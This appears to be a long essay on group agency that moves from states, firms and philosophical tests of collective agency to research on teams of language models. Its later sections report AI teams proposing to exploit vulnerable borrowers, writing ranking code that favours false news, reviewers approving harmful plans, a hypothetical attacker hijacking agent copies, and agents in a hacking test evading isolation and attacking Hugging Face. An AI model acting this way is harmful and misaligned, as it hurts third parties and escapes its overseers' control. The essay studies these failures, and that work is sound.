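Large bureaucracies have sometimes carried out a plan over many years. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, relying at first on mass vaccination. When this proved insufficient in some countries, its staff began searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Luck alone is unlikely to explain how the campaign kept its goal while changing its methods. But smallpox couldn't study the plan and respond to it as an enemy general can, so Betts's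 objections remain much stronger for war.

The missile crisis fits his more moderate conclusion. Kennedy wanted the missiles gone without a war, and the blockade and the secret deal were sensible ways to achieve this. But several accidents could have started a war, so the good result is weak evidence that Kennedy had the danger under control.

### Whether large groups can value more than survival

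*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about 1,000 people, such as states, can't communicate well enough to share complicated values. It also conjectures that, to the extent that they are agents at all, these groups mainly want to survive and seek power when it helps them do so.

The argument relies on Schelling points, which are options people choose without discussion because each expects the others to choose them. Two friends who have lost each other in a station, for example, may both go to the big clock. If members of a large group can't establish what they all value, they fall back on the most obvious common aim, which is to keep the group going. The notes cite communist states that turned to nationalism, and OpenAI and Anthropic as supposed safety laboratories that turned to increasing AI's capabilities. A small group can avoid this, and the notes give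 the example of Kongō Gumi, a Japanese builder that lasted almost 1,500 years, mostly as a small family business.

The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, gives better support for the conjecture. When vaccines had largely defeated the disease, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. Its members could probably agree more easily on keeping a successful organisation going than on any other single aim.

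But a large group can spread its values more easily than this argument implies. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, too many for everyone to negotiate with everyone else, but they can all read one manual, and an employer can hire people who already agree with it. The Forest Service had far more than 1,000 employees, and it got its rangers to share fairly detailed views on cutting timber and grazing cattle in this way. Its later disagreements suggest only that such shared values are hard to maintain.

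The historical examples are also biased. Organisations that care little about survival disappear sooner, so the ones we observe tend to care about it. Some very large groups have chosen to end. East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, and Czechoslovakia's voted in 1992 to dissolve the country. A defender of the conjecture could say that these states had stopped being coherent agents by then, but without an independent test of coherence, no case could count against it.

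### Whether states are persons

Alexander Wendt defends the strongest view of state agency in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004). He argues that people predict world politics remarkably well by attributing beliefs and intentions to states, and that this success would be a miracle if states had none. A state's intentions also can't be reduced to those of particular people because, like a firm's, they can outlast everyone who formed them. The United States, for instance, kept trying to contain the Soviet Union under the eight presidents after Harry Truman. Wendt also compares states to superorganisms such as ant colonies and, much more tentatively, considers whether states might be conscious.

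Many scholars accept predictions that treat the state as a person, but consider its personhood a useful fiction, like the "average family" in a budget forecast. Wendt replies that the fiction's success needs explaining. That is fair, but the explanation could be that officials have stable jobs, instructions and rivals, which would make their combined behaviour predictable whether or not the state had a mind.

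Colin Wight's *State Agency: Social Action Without Human Activity?* (2004) is probably the main reply. Wight accepts that states are real and that their powers are more than the sum of what their citizens could do separately. But he sees a state as a structure that gives people positions and powers, and he thinks only people use those powers. A president can order a blockade because of his office, but a person must still give the order and others must sail the ships. If we say that the state acted, we may stop asking which people acted.

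Wight's reply doesn't refute group agency in the behavioural sense, since any agent acts through its parts. It is a stronger objection to calling the state a person, because the parts of a state can deliberate and refuse. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping small charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. According to one crew member, its exhausted captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo but gave up the idea after talking with two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov. If he had fired, other governments would have said that the Soviet Union had attacked, although Khrushchev was trying to avoid a war.

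## How to tell whether a group is one agent

Philosophers disagree about whether groups such as states and firms act in their own right or only their members ever act. One example is whether the Soviet Union, or only the submarine's captain, would have attacked. Both sides can describe any single event in their own terms, so it is hard to find evidence that favours either.

### Realists and their critics

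Deborah Tollefsen, a group-agent realist, applies Dennett's intentional stance to organisations in *Groups as Agents* (2015). People explain and predict what companies do by attributing beliefs and aims to them, and because this works, she concludes that companies really have them. List and Pettit add that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, as when the worker-owned company buys a guard that every employee opposes. If the two never differed, talk about the group would just be a shorter way of talking about the members.

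Kirk Ludwig reduces group action to individual action by analysing what sentences about groups mean. "Ames, Bose and Cole lifted a crate" could mean that each of them lifted one alone, or that all three contributed to a single lifting. In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), Ludwig argues that the second reading describes one event with several agents and doesn't require a further agent made up of the three. Firms look harder to reduce, because a firm can announce a price rise while nearly all of its members do nothing. Ludwig answers that a spokeswoman's words count as the firm's announcement because people accept her role as its speaker, so the announcement consists of her act and their acceptance.

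On a third view, group agents are useful fictions. Moen (2023) defends this view in *Groups as fictional agents* and discusses three uses of the fiction that Pettit had identified. It can be an abbreviation, as it was for the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin. It can express the authority of whoever speaks for the group, as in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state. It can also serve as a scientific model. For example, a theorist of international relations may say that country A wants to cut its defence budget if it believes country B will do the same, without thinking that either country has a mind. Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market wants is a metaphor, but he denies that the same is true of talk about well-organised groups.

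Moen relies on the parsimony principle that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He argues that individuals control a group's judgments by setting its agenda and voting strategically. Even if a discussion ends in a set of judgments that no member holds, he sees no need to attribute a mind to the group, because all the reasoning took place in the members' heads.

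### What evidence can decide

Successful predictions can't settle the dispute between Tollefsen and Moen, because Moen expects a useful fiction to predict well. Suppose the government doubles the tax on port land and the bicycle firm moves inland. Tollefsen, Ludwig and Moen could all have predicted the move. Tollefsen can say that the firm wanted profit and believed the inland site was now cheaper, while Ludwig and Moen can say that the directors voted for the move and the managers arranged it.

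Evidence that members carried out everything attributed to the group doesn't settle the dispute either. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and on how the group is organised, so they would expect to find votes and memos behind every decision.

Replacing the members is a more informative test. If the firm keeps pursuing profit after all three directors have left, a forecast based on the firm's goal will still work, and one based on the old directors' personal wishes probably won't. This counts against explanations based only on particular people. But Ludwig can explain the firm's continued pursuit of profit by the roles the new directors have accepted.

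An experiment could also test Moen's claim that the members' concerns determine a group's judgments whatever procedure it uses. Researchers could pay volunteers to act as judges, with bonuses that depend on the verdict. Half the courts would vote on the premises and half on the verdict. Both halves should reach the same verdicts if Moen is right, but the verdicts should differ if many volunteers vote honestly despite the bonuses. Moen could reply that honest votes are also the acts of individuals, so the experiment would show how much procedures matter, but not whether groups have minds.

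The remaining disagreement is about what parsimony means. A model of the bicycle firm as a single profit-seeker has far fewer parts than a model of three directors and forty engineers, but it adds a mind to the forty-three that everyone already accepts. A realist can measure parsimony by the number of parts in the model, while Moen measures it by the number of minds, and no experiment can show which to count. Researchers can make more progress by asking which groups behave as a model with one goal-seeker predicts, and under which changes in circumstances they do so.

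### A test based on interventions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a formal test of whether a group is one agent in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. An observer starts with a detailed model of the group, which includes what each member wants and how each responds to the others. She then proposes a simpler model, in which one goal-seeker replaces several members, and a translation from the detailed model to the simpler one. The translation covers results, so that three directors' votes on where to build become the firm's single choice of site. It also covers interventions, or changes made from outside. For example, a bonus that makes each director keener on the port site might become a higher value for that site in the firm's utility function.

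The observer can now predict the effect of an intervention in two ways. She can make the change in the detailed model, see what the members do, and translate the result. Or she can translate the change first and see what the single goal-seeker does in the simple model. If both methods give the same answer for every intervention that the translation covers, and when nobody intervenes, the simple model is a faithful summary of the group, and the group counts as an agent with the goal in that model. A stronger version of the test also requires every change that can be made in the simple model to correspond to some change in the detailed one.

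Interventions are necessary because very different models can fit the same history. Suppose the firm chose the port for its last three plants. It may have been seeking profit, since the port was cheapest. Or Ames may prefer the port because she lives there, and she may always get her way. If the port's rent doubles, the first explanation predicts that the firm will move, and the second does not.

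A common goal isn't enough to make a group a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who have the same utility function but choose separately. For example, two business partners might each have to pick a market without talking. They earn 2 if both go to the large market, 1 if both go to the small one, and nothing if they split up. If both are at the small market, neither can gain by moving alone, so they may stay there. If they do, treating them as one agent gives the wrong prediction, because a single agent in control of both partners would always choose the large market.

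The partners would pass the test if each chose as though the other would respond to her choice. Each would then expect that going to the large market would bring the other there too. So even if members want exactly the same thing, whether they form one agent depends partly on how they reason about one another.

### A goal that predicts nothing

Without some restriction on goals, everything would pass the test. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same number. An agent with this function has no reason to prefer one act to another, so anything it does is among its best choices. This model rules out no behavior, so it makes no false predictions even about a chair, whether the chair stays in its corner or falls out of a window.

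To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs in at least two situations. A policy here is the rule that connects what the agent observes with what it does. The chair has the same policy in every situation, and so does an ordinary thermostat, although its output varies. If somebody replaced the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder, while a person operating the switch would soon reverse her policy.

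This restriction is not enough, however. Suppose damp warps the thermostat's spring, so that the thermostat switches at 18 degrees in dry weather and at 22 in wet weather. Its policy now differs between two situations, but a constant utility function still fits it. Calling the system an agent is informative only if the observer also chooses a utility function that rules out some of the things the system could have done.

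### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems, a common type of learning program, show how a whole can pursue a goal, in this case reward, that none of its parts pursues. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy, so it does as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. The actor takes the action with the highest prediction and is scored on that prediction, whatever the real reward turns out to be.

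Suppose such a system flies a delivery drone and chooses between two routes. The river route gets the drone to the customer before noon with probability 0.7 and the town route with probability 0.2. The system earns a reward with probability 0.9 if the parcel arrives when the customer wants it, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic makes these predictions:

| | River route | Town route |
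|---|---|---|
| Customer wants mornings | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Customer wants afternoons | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The first figure, for example, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1. When the customer wants mornings, the actor takes the river route. If the customer switches to afternoons, the critic's predictions change and the actor takes the town route. A single agent that wanted only the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for any such probabilities.

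The system as a whole clearly aims for the right arrival time, even though a standard method for working out incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence what happens between action and reward, which here is the arrival time. The test also resolves this puzzle by giving an argument for treating the system as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 without arguing for it.

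The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic, but a real critic has to learn and makes mistakes. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so it cannot represent someone tampering with the critic. If a hacker fixed the critic's predictions at 0.3 for the river and 0.8 for the town, the actor would take the town route whatever the customer wanted. Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, where branch managers kept trying to raise the number of accounts after that number had stopped tracking profit. A model of the bank as a single profit-seeker would have worked until then.

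### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the simple model passes the stronger version of the test, each part of the supposed agent follows a fixed policy whatever changes elsewhere, and the translation never merges different inputs to the supposed agent into one. This is because the whole then has a fixed policy too, which a non-trivial agent does not.

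The condition about inputs prevents a false impression of change. Suppose the clerks in a sales office accept every cash order and refuse every credit order. If 80 per cent of orders are for cash, a model that records only the arrival of an order will show the office accepting 80 per cent of orders. If a recession cuts the share of cash orders to 30 per cent, the office will seem to have become much stricter. A model that recorded cash and credit orders separately would show that the office's policy had not changed.

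The proposition can rule out that a group is one agent, but it cannot establish that a group is one. For example, the partners at the small market can both change their policies, yet they do not act as one agent.

It also implies a stricter standard of agency than the one ant colonies seemed to meet. In the threshold model, each ant accepts or rejects nests by a fixed rule. If dark nests began to flood, the ants would go on choosing them until natural selection changed the rule. Such a colony reaches a good nest in many situations, which is enough for a modest kind of agency. But it doesn't revise its policy when the policy stops serving its needs.

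### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the test to a simulation of five countries, with 99 to 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and were harmed by the world total. An intervention made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers then calculated the pollution levels at which no citizen could do better by changing only their own vote.

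The simple model replaced the citizens with five countries, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and measured its errors on 500 others. They compared these errors with those of a baseline forecast in which interventions had no effect.

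One of the three ways of voting they tried was the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Citizens report how much they would gain or lose from each level of pollution, and the country chooses the level with the highest total. Each citizen pays an amount equal to the loss his or her report causes the others. Suppose that high pollution, compared with low, is worth 5 to Ada, 4 to Ben and −7 to Cleo. The total is 2, so the country chooses high pollution. Without Ada it would have chosen low pollution, and Ben and Cleo together would have been better off by 3, so Ada pays 3. Cleo could get low pollution by claiming a loss of 20, but she would have to pay 9 to avoid a loss of 7. Each citizen therefore does best by reporting honestly.

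Under median voting, citizens name the levels they want and the country adopts the middle one. Under a random dictator, the country picks a citizen at random and that citizen's preferences decide. The table gives the average error, added up over the five countries:

| | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
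| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

The first result was predictable, because summing the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the researchers assumed for countries. This mechanism guarantees that each country is an agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

The result for median voting is more interesting but harder to interpret. After each intervention, the network could assign every country a new taste for pollution, and for any five pollution levels there are five tastes that would make those levels the countries' best choices. A network that learned the pattern of results could therefore predict pollution accurately even if the countries didn't behave like agents. The baseline is also weak, since it ignores the interventions. A better comparison would be a similar network that predicted pollution directly, with no agents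 in the model. A stricter test would let each country's taste depend only on its own citizens.

A group ruled by a random dictator can fail to act as one agent even though a perfectly coherent person makes each decision. Two draws from the same population can produce very different levels of pollution, and no single set of preferences predicts both. Ngo favours the same mechanism, the random ballot, for combining members' values. A coalition that drew a new dictator for each decision would be hard to predict as one agent, but one that drew once and kept the result would behave like the winner.

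Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and chose simplicity over realism. The citizens face a single decision, and their preferences follow one formula with randomly drawn parameters. Except under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, the researchers also had to assume that interventions change a country's taste for its own pollution but not how it weighs the world total. Because the framework describes members who have settled into stable choices, it is little help in understanding groups whose members are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling.

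### Language models that guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) uses a different test and looks for information that a group's members carry only in combination. Suppose a lamp is on when, and only when, exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, an observer has to see both to learn anything about whether the lamp is on. Riedl calls this kind of joint information synergy. Its opposite is redundancy, as when two clocks show the same time.

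He tested groups of language models with a guessing game. Each model names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The models can't communicate, see one another's guesses or learn how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten models all guess 25 and the target is 300, the total is 50 too low. If each then adds 10, the total is 50 too high, and it can swing back and forth for a long time. To succeed, some models have to change their guesses while others keep theirs the same. Groups of people reliably solve the game by developing such roles.

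Riedl ran 600 groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in three conditions. A third of the groups got only the instructions for the game. In another third, each copy also got a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The rest got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl tested whether two models' current guesses jointly predicted their next guesses better than either did alone. He also tested whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than all the individual guesses did when their contributions were added up. In a third test, he measured how well three models' guesses predicted the group's next error, compared with the guesses of the best pair. He compared the results with scrambled data in which he had mixed up the models' identities or shifted their guesses in time.

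He found evidence of synergy in all three conditions. But on the measure that uses the group's total error, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent significance level, no more than would be expected by chance. The evidence on this measure therefore comes from statistics that pool many groups.

The conditions differed more clearly in other ways. Three models' guesses predicted the group's next error only in groups whose members were told to think about the others. The models in these groups also had the most consistent differences in how they guessed. Looking at three models instead of the best pair added almost nothing, so their coordination seems to have been fairly simple. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of models into an integrated group.

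But these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with both did better. Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved performance indirectly by increasing synergy, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three had success rates similar to GPT-4.1's and also showed synergy. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, usually kept swinging between high and low totals. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the unclear feedback. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and Riedl used only one game, so newer models or other tasks could give different results.

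Riedl's measures need only a record of what the members did, whereas the causal test needs a detailed model of what they would do under many interventions. But synergy is not evidence of a goal. The lamp and its switches have perfect synergy but no goal, and Riedl notes that similar structure appears in simple processes such as contagion. The groups he gave the plainest instructions showed strong synergy but failed to coordinate on the target. A firm whose staff all follow one owner's orders may show little synergy and still pursue profit very effectively. A group could therefore pass either test and fail the other.

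### Whether agency depends on the observer

In each of these tests, the observer has to decide what to include in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, which requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets each condition only after making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

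The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling her way with a stick, which may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, a courier who works only for the bicycle firm but owns his van may count as part of the firm or as part of its surroundings. Whether the firm is the source of its own actions depends on which causes the observer includes. If a parent company orders the firm to close a plant, a model that leaves out the parent will show the firm making the decision.

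The observer has to choose which goals count, because almost any behaviour, including the chair's, fits some goal. The observer also has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A clerk who always refuses credit in a recession and grants it in a boom can be described as adapting to the economy or as following one fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames are better than others once an observer has decided what to predict. If she wants to know how the firm will respond to a tax on vans, a boundary that leaves out the courier will probably mislead her. Abel and colleagues also suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing frames. A property can depend on a frame and still be measured and regulated, as speed is.

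The causal test has an explicit frame, and the result can change with it. The actor-critic system is one agent with respect to changes in the customer's wishes but not with respect to tampering with the critic. The business partners are one agent if they reason in one way and two if they reason in another. Anyone who says that a group passed the test should therefore say which interventions the observer considered and what kind of reasoning she assumed.

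Frame-dependence applies to people as well as groups, so it doesn't favour individuals. An observer has to choose a boundary for the woman with the stick just as she does for the firm with the courier. If Moen wants to say that only individuals are real agents, he needs a reason to stop at people instead of going on to the parts of their brains. He has a practical one, since nobody can yet predict a vote from the directors' neurons, while their beliefs and desires are often enough. But the same reason sometimes favours the group. A historian explaining Soviet foreign policy over twenty years will usually do better with a model of one state, whereas an American commander who wanted to know what the submarine would do in the next ten minutes needed a model of its officers.

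## How groups of AI models act together

The officers on the Soviet submarine could argue with their captain because each had his own memories, judgment and wish to survive. A group of AI models may be much less varied. Developers often build a team by running several copies of one language model, giving each a role and letting them message one another. Both the individual copies and the team as a whole may be agents.

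### Members that a developer can copy

When the bicycle firm loses its sales director, it has to find and train a replacement, who will have different opinions and ambitions. A developer who wants another sales agent starts a new copy of the model, with the same abilities and tendencies as the old one. The Forest Service needed forestry schools, manuals and frequent transfers to make nearly 800 rangers think alike. Copies of a model are alike from the start, although their answers vary because the process that generates their words is partly random.

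A developer states the copies' goal in a prompt, the written instructions given to a model. The developer can then change one sentence of the prompt and run the whole team again to see what difference it makes, which no firm can do with its directors. The developer can also usually read every message, and often the reasoning that a copy writes down before it acts, though this reasoning may leave out some of what led to the act.

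These features remove some causes of fragmentation. The sales director misreported demand because of her bonus, whereas a copy has no salary or career. It can also send another copy its complete notes in seconds instead of a one-line summary. But a developer can recreate the conflict of interest by scoring each copy on its own task, since a copy trained to get high scores may hide a failure.

Information also remains divided among copies of a model. Each copy has what it learned in training and whatever is in its context, the text it is working from. If one copy has read the accounts and another has read the customers' complaints, they differ in much the same way as a finance director and a sales director. If every copy reads everything the others write, the amount of reading grows much faster than the team. When 100 copies each write a page an hour, the team reads 9,900 pages an hour, and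 1,000 copies would read 999,000. A large team therefore needs departments and has to rely on summaries, which leave out some of the information.

Most copies of an AI model run for minutes or days and then stop. A later copy has no memory of their work and must rely on any notes it finds, so a team's plans last only as long as its records.

Similarity makes copies less reliable at checking one another. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake one time in five. Five reviewers who err independently will all miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), but five copies that overlook exactly the same cases will all miss it one time in five. The US Navy gained a lot from having several teams work on the same Polaris component, but only because the teams didn't all fail for the same reason.

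Developers accept these problems because teams of models can get more done. In June 2025 engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a lead model directing several others did about 90 per cent better than a single model on the company's own test of research tasks. The teams also processed roughly four times as much text as single agents usually do, which probably explains part of the gain.

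### Limited services or a new agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a single powerful agent. Under his scheme, called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each do a limited job, such as translating a text or checking a design, with limited time and resources and no goals beyond that job. Such services could even do the work of improving AI.

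If the bicycle firm wanted a new plant, one service would forecast demand, three would propose sites, another would look for flaws in the proposals, and the directors would choose. Goals, awareness, planning and implementation would stay separate. Drexler expected such critics to catch a proposer that was steering the firm towards a goal of its own. The critics might collude with the proposer, but he thought developers could prevent this by using systems with different designs, training and information, and by limiting what the systems could tell one another.

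*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and others, lists seven risk factors, including emergent agency, in which a group of AI systems has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A system that is safe because it has a narrow skill or no long-term memory may no longer be safe when other systems supply what it lacks. For instance, one system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that makes chemicals could together develop dangerous compounds.

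The two positions are closer than they look, because both depend on what connects the services. If the directors read the proposals and choose among them, the services are part of the directors' planning. If software passes each service's output to the next and then orders the steel, the services form an agent, even if nobody meant to build one. A firm has a reason to let software take over, because waiting for the directors at every step is slow. Drexler's proposal therefore seems technically possible but hard to stick to in a competitive market.

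A group of AI models can combine its members' abilities. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that a person could get harmful results by dividing a task among models that were each safe alone. The person supplied the goal in that case, and it is harder to tell whether a group can acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Experiments can at least show whether a team makes different choices from a single copy of the same model with the same instructions.

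### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI organizations with individual agents on twelve tasks in which making money conflicts with behaving well. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They measured ethics by how closely the results followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude and trains it on.

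In one experiment, a simulated consultancy and a single model each worked on ten tasks. In the consultancy, models played managers, specialists and interns and wrote to one another by email. The single model received the list of roles and was told to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing its report. Each task resembled a case in which an American federal agency had penalised a company. In one, a bank asks how to earn more from consumer loans and mentions that poorer households and some minorities are its most profitable borrowers. Seven grader models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for ethics.

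The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to recommend fifty articles from a news collection, chosen to attract the most views. False stories in the collection tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In these tasks the researchers could measure the results directly, by counting views, false stories, costs and missed cases.

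They ran each consultancy task fifteen times and each software task fifty times, and converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much an organisation's average score differed from a single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and for the later Opus 4.5:

| | Consultancy | News | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Opus 4.1 | +0.550 | +0.087 | +0.163 |
| Ethics, Opus 4.1 | −0.483 | −0.142 | −0.154 |
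| Business, Opus 4.5 | +0.062 | +0.098 | +0.013 |
| Ethics, Opus 4.5 | −0.045 | −0.142 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations did better business than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a blog post by Shen and colleagues, reports that in the bank setting a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed to find customers in poor postal districts, keep them refinancing their loans, and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators.

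Single agents scored higher on ethics than groups partly because they refused more often, and a refusal usually gets full marks. This explains about a fifth of the gap. In the consultancy, Shen and colleagues found an average gap of 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale, and 2.27 points when they left out every refusal.

The gap also doesn't seem to come from graders that reward cautious wording. The researchers showed 74 proposals to people who didn't know which kind of system had written them, and asked what would happen if the proposals were carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the organisations' averaged 0.38. The judges were paid members of the public, and only one rated each proposal, so the check supports the direction of the result more than its exact size.

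The results depended heavily on the model. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, behaved much like Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent, the gap between single agents and teams almost vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis task. It stayed the same size in the news task because both became more careful by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini got poor business results because they often failed to format emails correctly. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap in newer models is unknown.

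### Where the ethics went

Shen and colleagues read the models' messages to find out what had gone wrong. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, completed them without raising any. Some of the agents with narrow tasks ignored emails from those that had raised concerns and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal received messages mostly from agents with no objections. Other agents were too compliant to reject a colleague's bad plan and added a warning to it instead.

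Cyert and March described something similar in firms, where each department treats its own problem as the whole problem. But these AI copies had no departmental budgets to defend. Dividing the work was enough to narrow their view, even though each copy would have objected if it had seen the whole task.

One agent on a news team promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that gave articles a higher priority the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88 per cent of the team's fifty recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent in the matching run. The team's recommendations attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The team recommended so many false stories because one part of it had misunderstood what another part was for, not because it had weighed truth against popularity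 and chosen popularity. A reviewer who read both files could have seen the contradiction. Someone who inferred from these results that the team valued misinformation would probably predict its next program badly.

Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. In another run, an agent that had built a balanced way to rank articles approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which extra review failed to close the gap, but the paper gives no results from them. It leaves monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work.

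These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the scores. Teams also tried a wider range of methods than single agents did. In the sepsis task, single agents mostly gave a model a plain instruction, while teams experimented with worked examples and other techniques. A wider search will find more extreme solutions, including profitable and harmful ones, even if every agent keeps ethics in mind. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could divide the work as before but attach the full ethical requirements to every subtask.

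Shen and colleagues sampled ninety consultancies of 3 to 16 AI agents, some hierarchical and some flat. The results depended on how many members had prompts telling them to ignore ethics, and the organisation's structure made little difference. In the organisations with the best trade-offs between business and ethics, either all members had such prompts or none did. Adding a few members with these prompts to an organisation that had none lowered its ethics without a matching gain in business. Conflicting goals made these mixed groups less effective, as they do in firms, even though every member was a copy of the same model.

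### How group size changes a choice

A group of copies can also settle on something its members did not prefer at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each game, two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers both players' choices from its last five games. Nobody asks the whole group to agree, but nearly all groups end up using a single word.

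The researchers used four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory of up to five games, because running a model for every move in large groups would have taken too much computation. A game has four possible results, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 such memories. Simulated agents then chose words with the recorded probabilities.

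Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference their members already had, and sometimes developed one when the members had none. They could also reverse a preference their members had. For example, a single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A reversal can happen because a model's first choice doesn't show how it will respond to experience. Suppose copies choose word A with probability 0.6 in their first game. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch each chooses B with probability 0.9. If everyone in a large group plays once a round, 16 per cent of the pairs match on B in the first round and 48 per cent fail to match. B's share in the second round is therefore 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.9, or about 59 per cent, and it rises to 79 and then 92 per cent in the next two rounds. A group of two may avoid this, because it has a 36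 per cent chance of matching on A in the first round and then repeating it for ever.

Chance matters less as groups grow. Copies of GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

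Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for very large groups. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts the agents that lose memory *k* by playing another game. The sum counts those that gain it, since *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after playing an agent with memory *j*. The equation contains no random element, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. In a few cases that result is a lasting mixture, as when large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young".

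Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a departure from the members' own initial preferences, not from human values. Their models chose between two words, with no right answer. The groups contained copies of only one model, and any copy could meet any other. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who tests a team of ten and then deploys a thousand, because the larger group may reliably choose something the smaller one chose only occasionally.

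Conformity can also make a bad choice permanent. Suppose each of 100 copies will support a harmful plan only if more than 60 members already do. If 50 support it, they all soon drop it. But if an attacker takes control of 15 opponents and makes them speak for the plan, support reaches 65 and everyone else joins. When the attacker leaves, the other 85 still support the plan, so the 15 join them. Tested alone, each copy would oppose the plan.

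### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer hacking, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed account of how they organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

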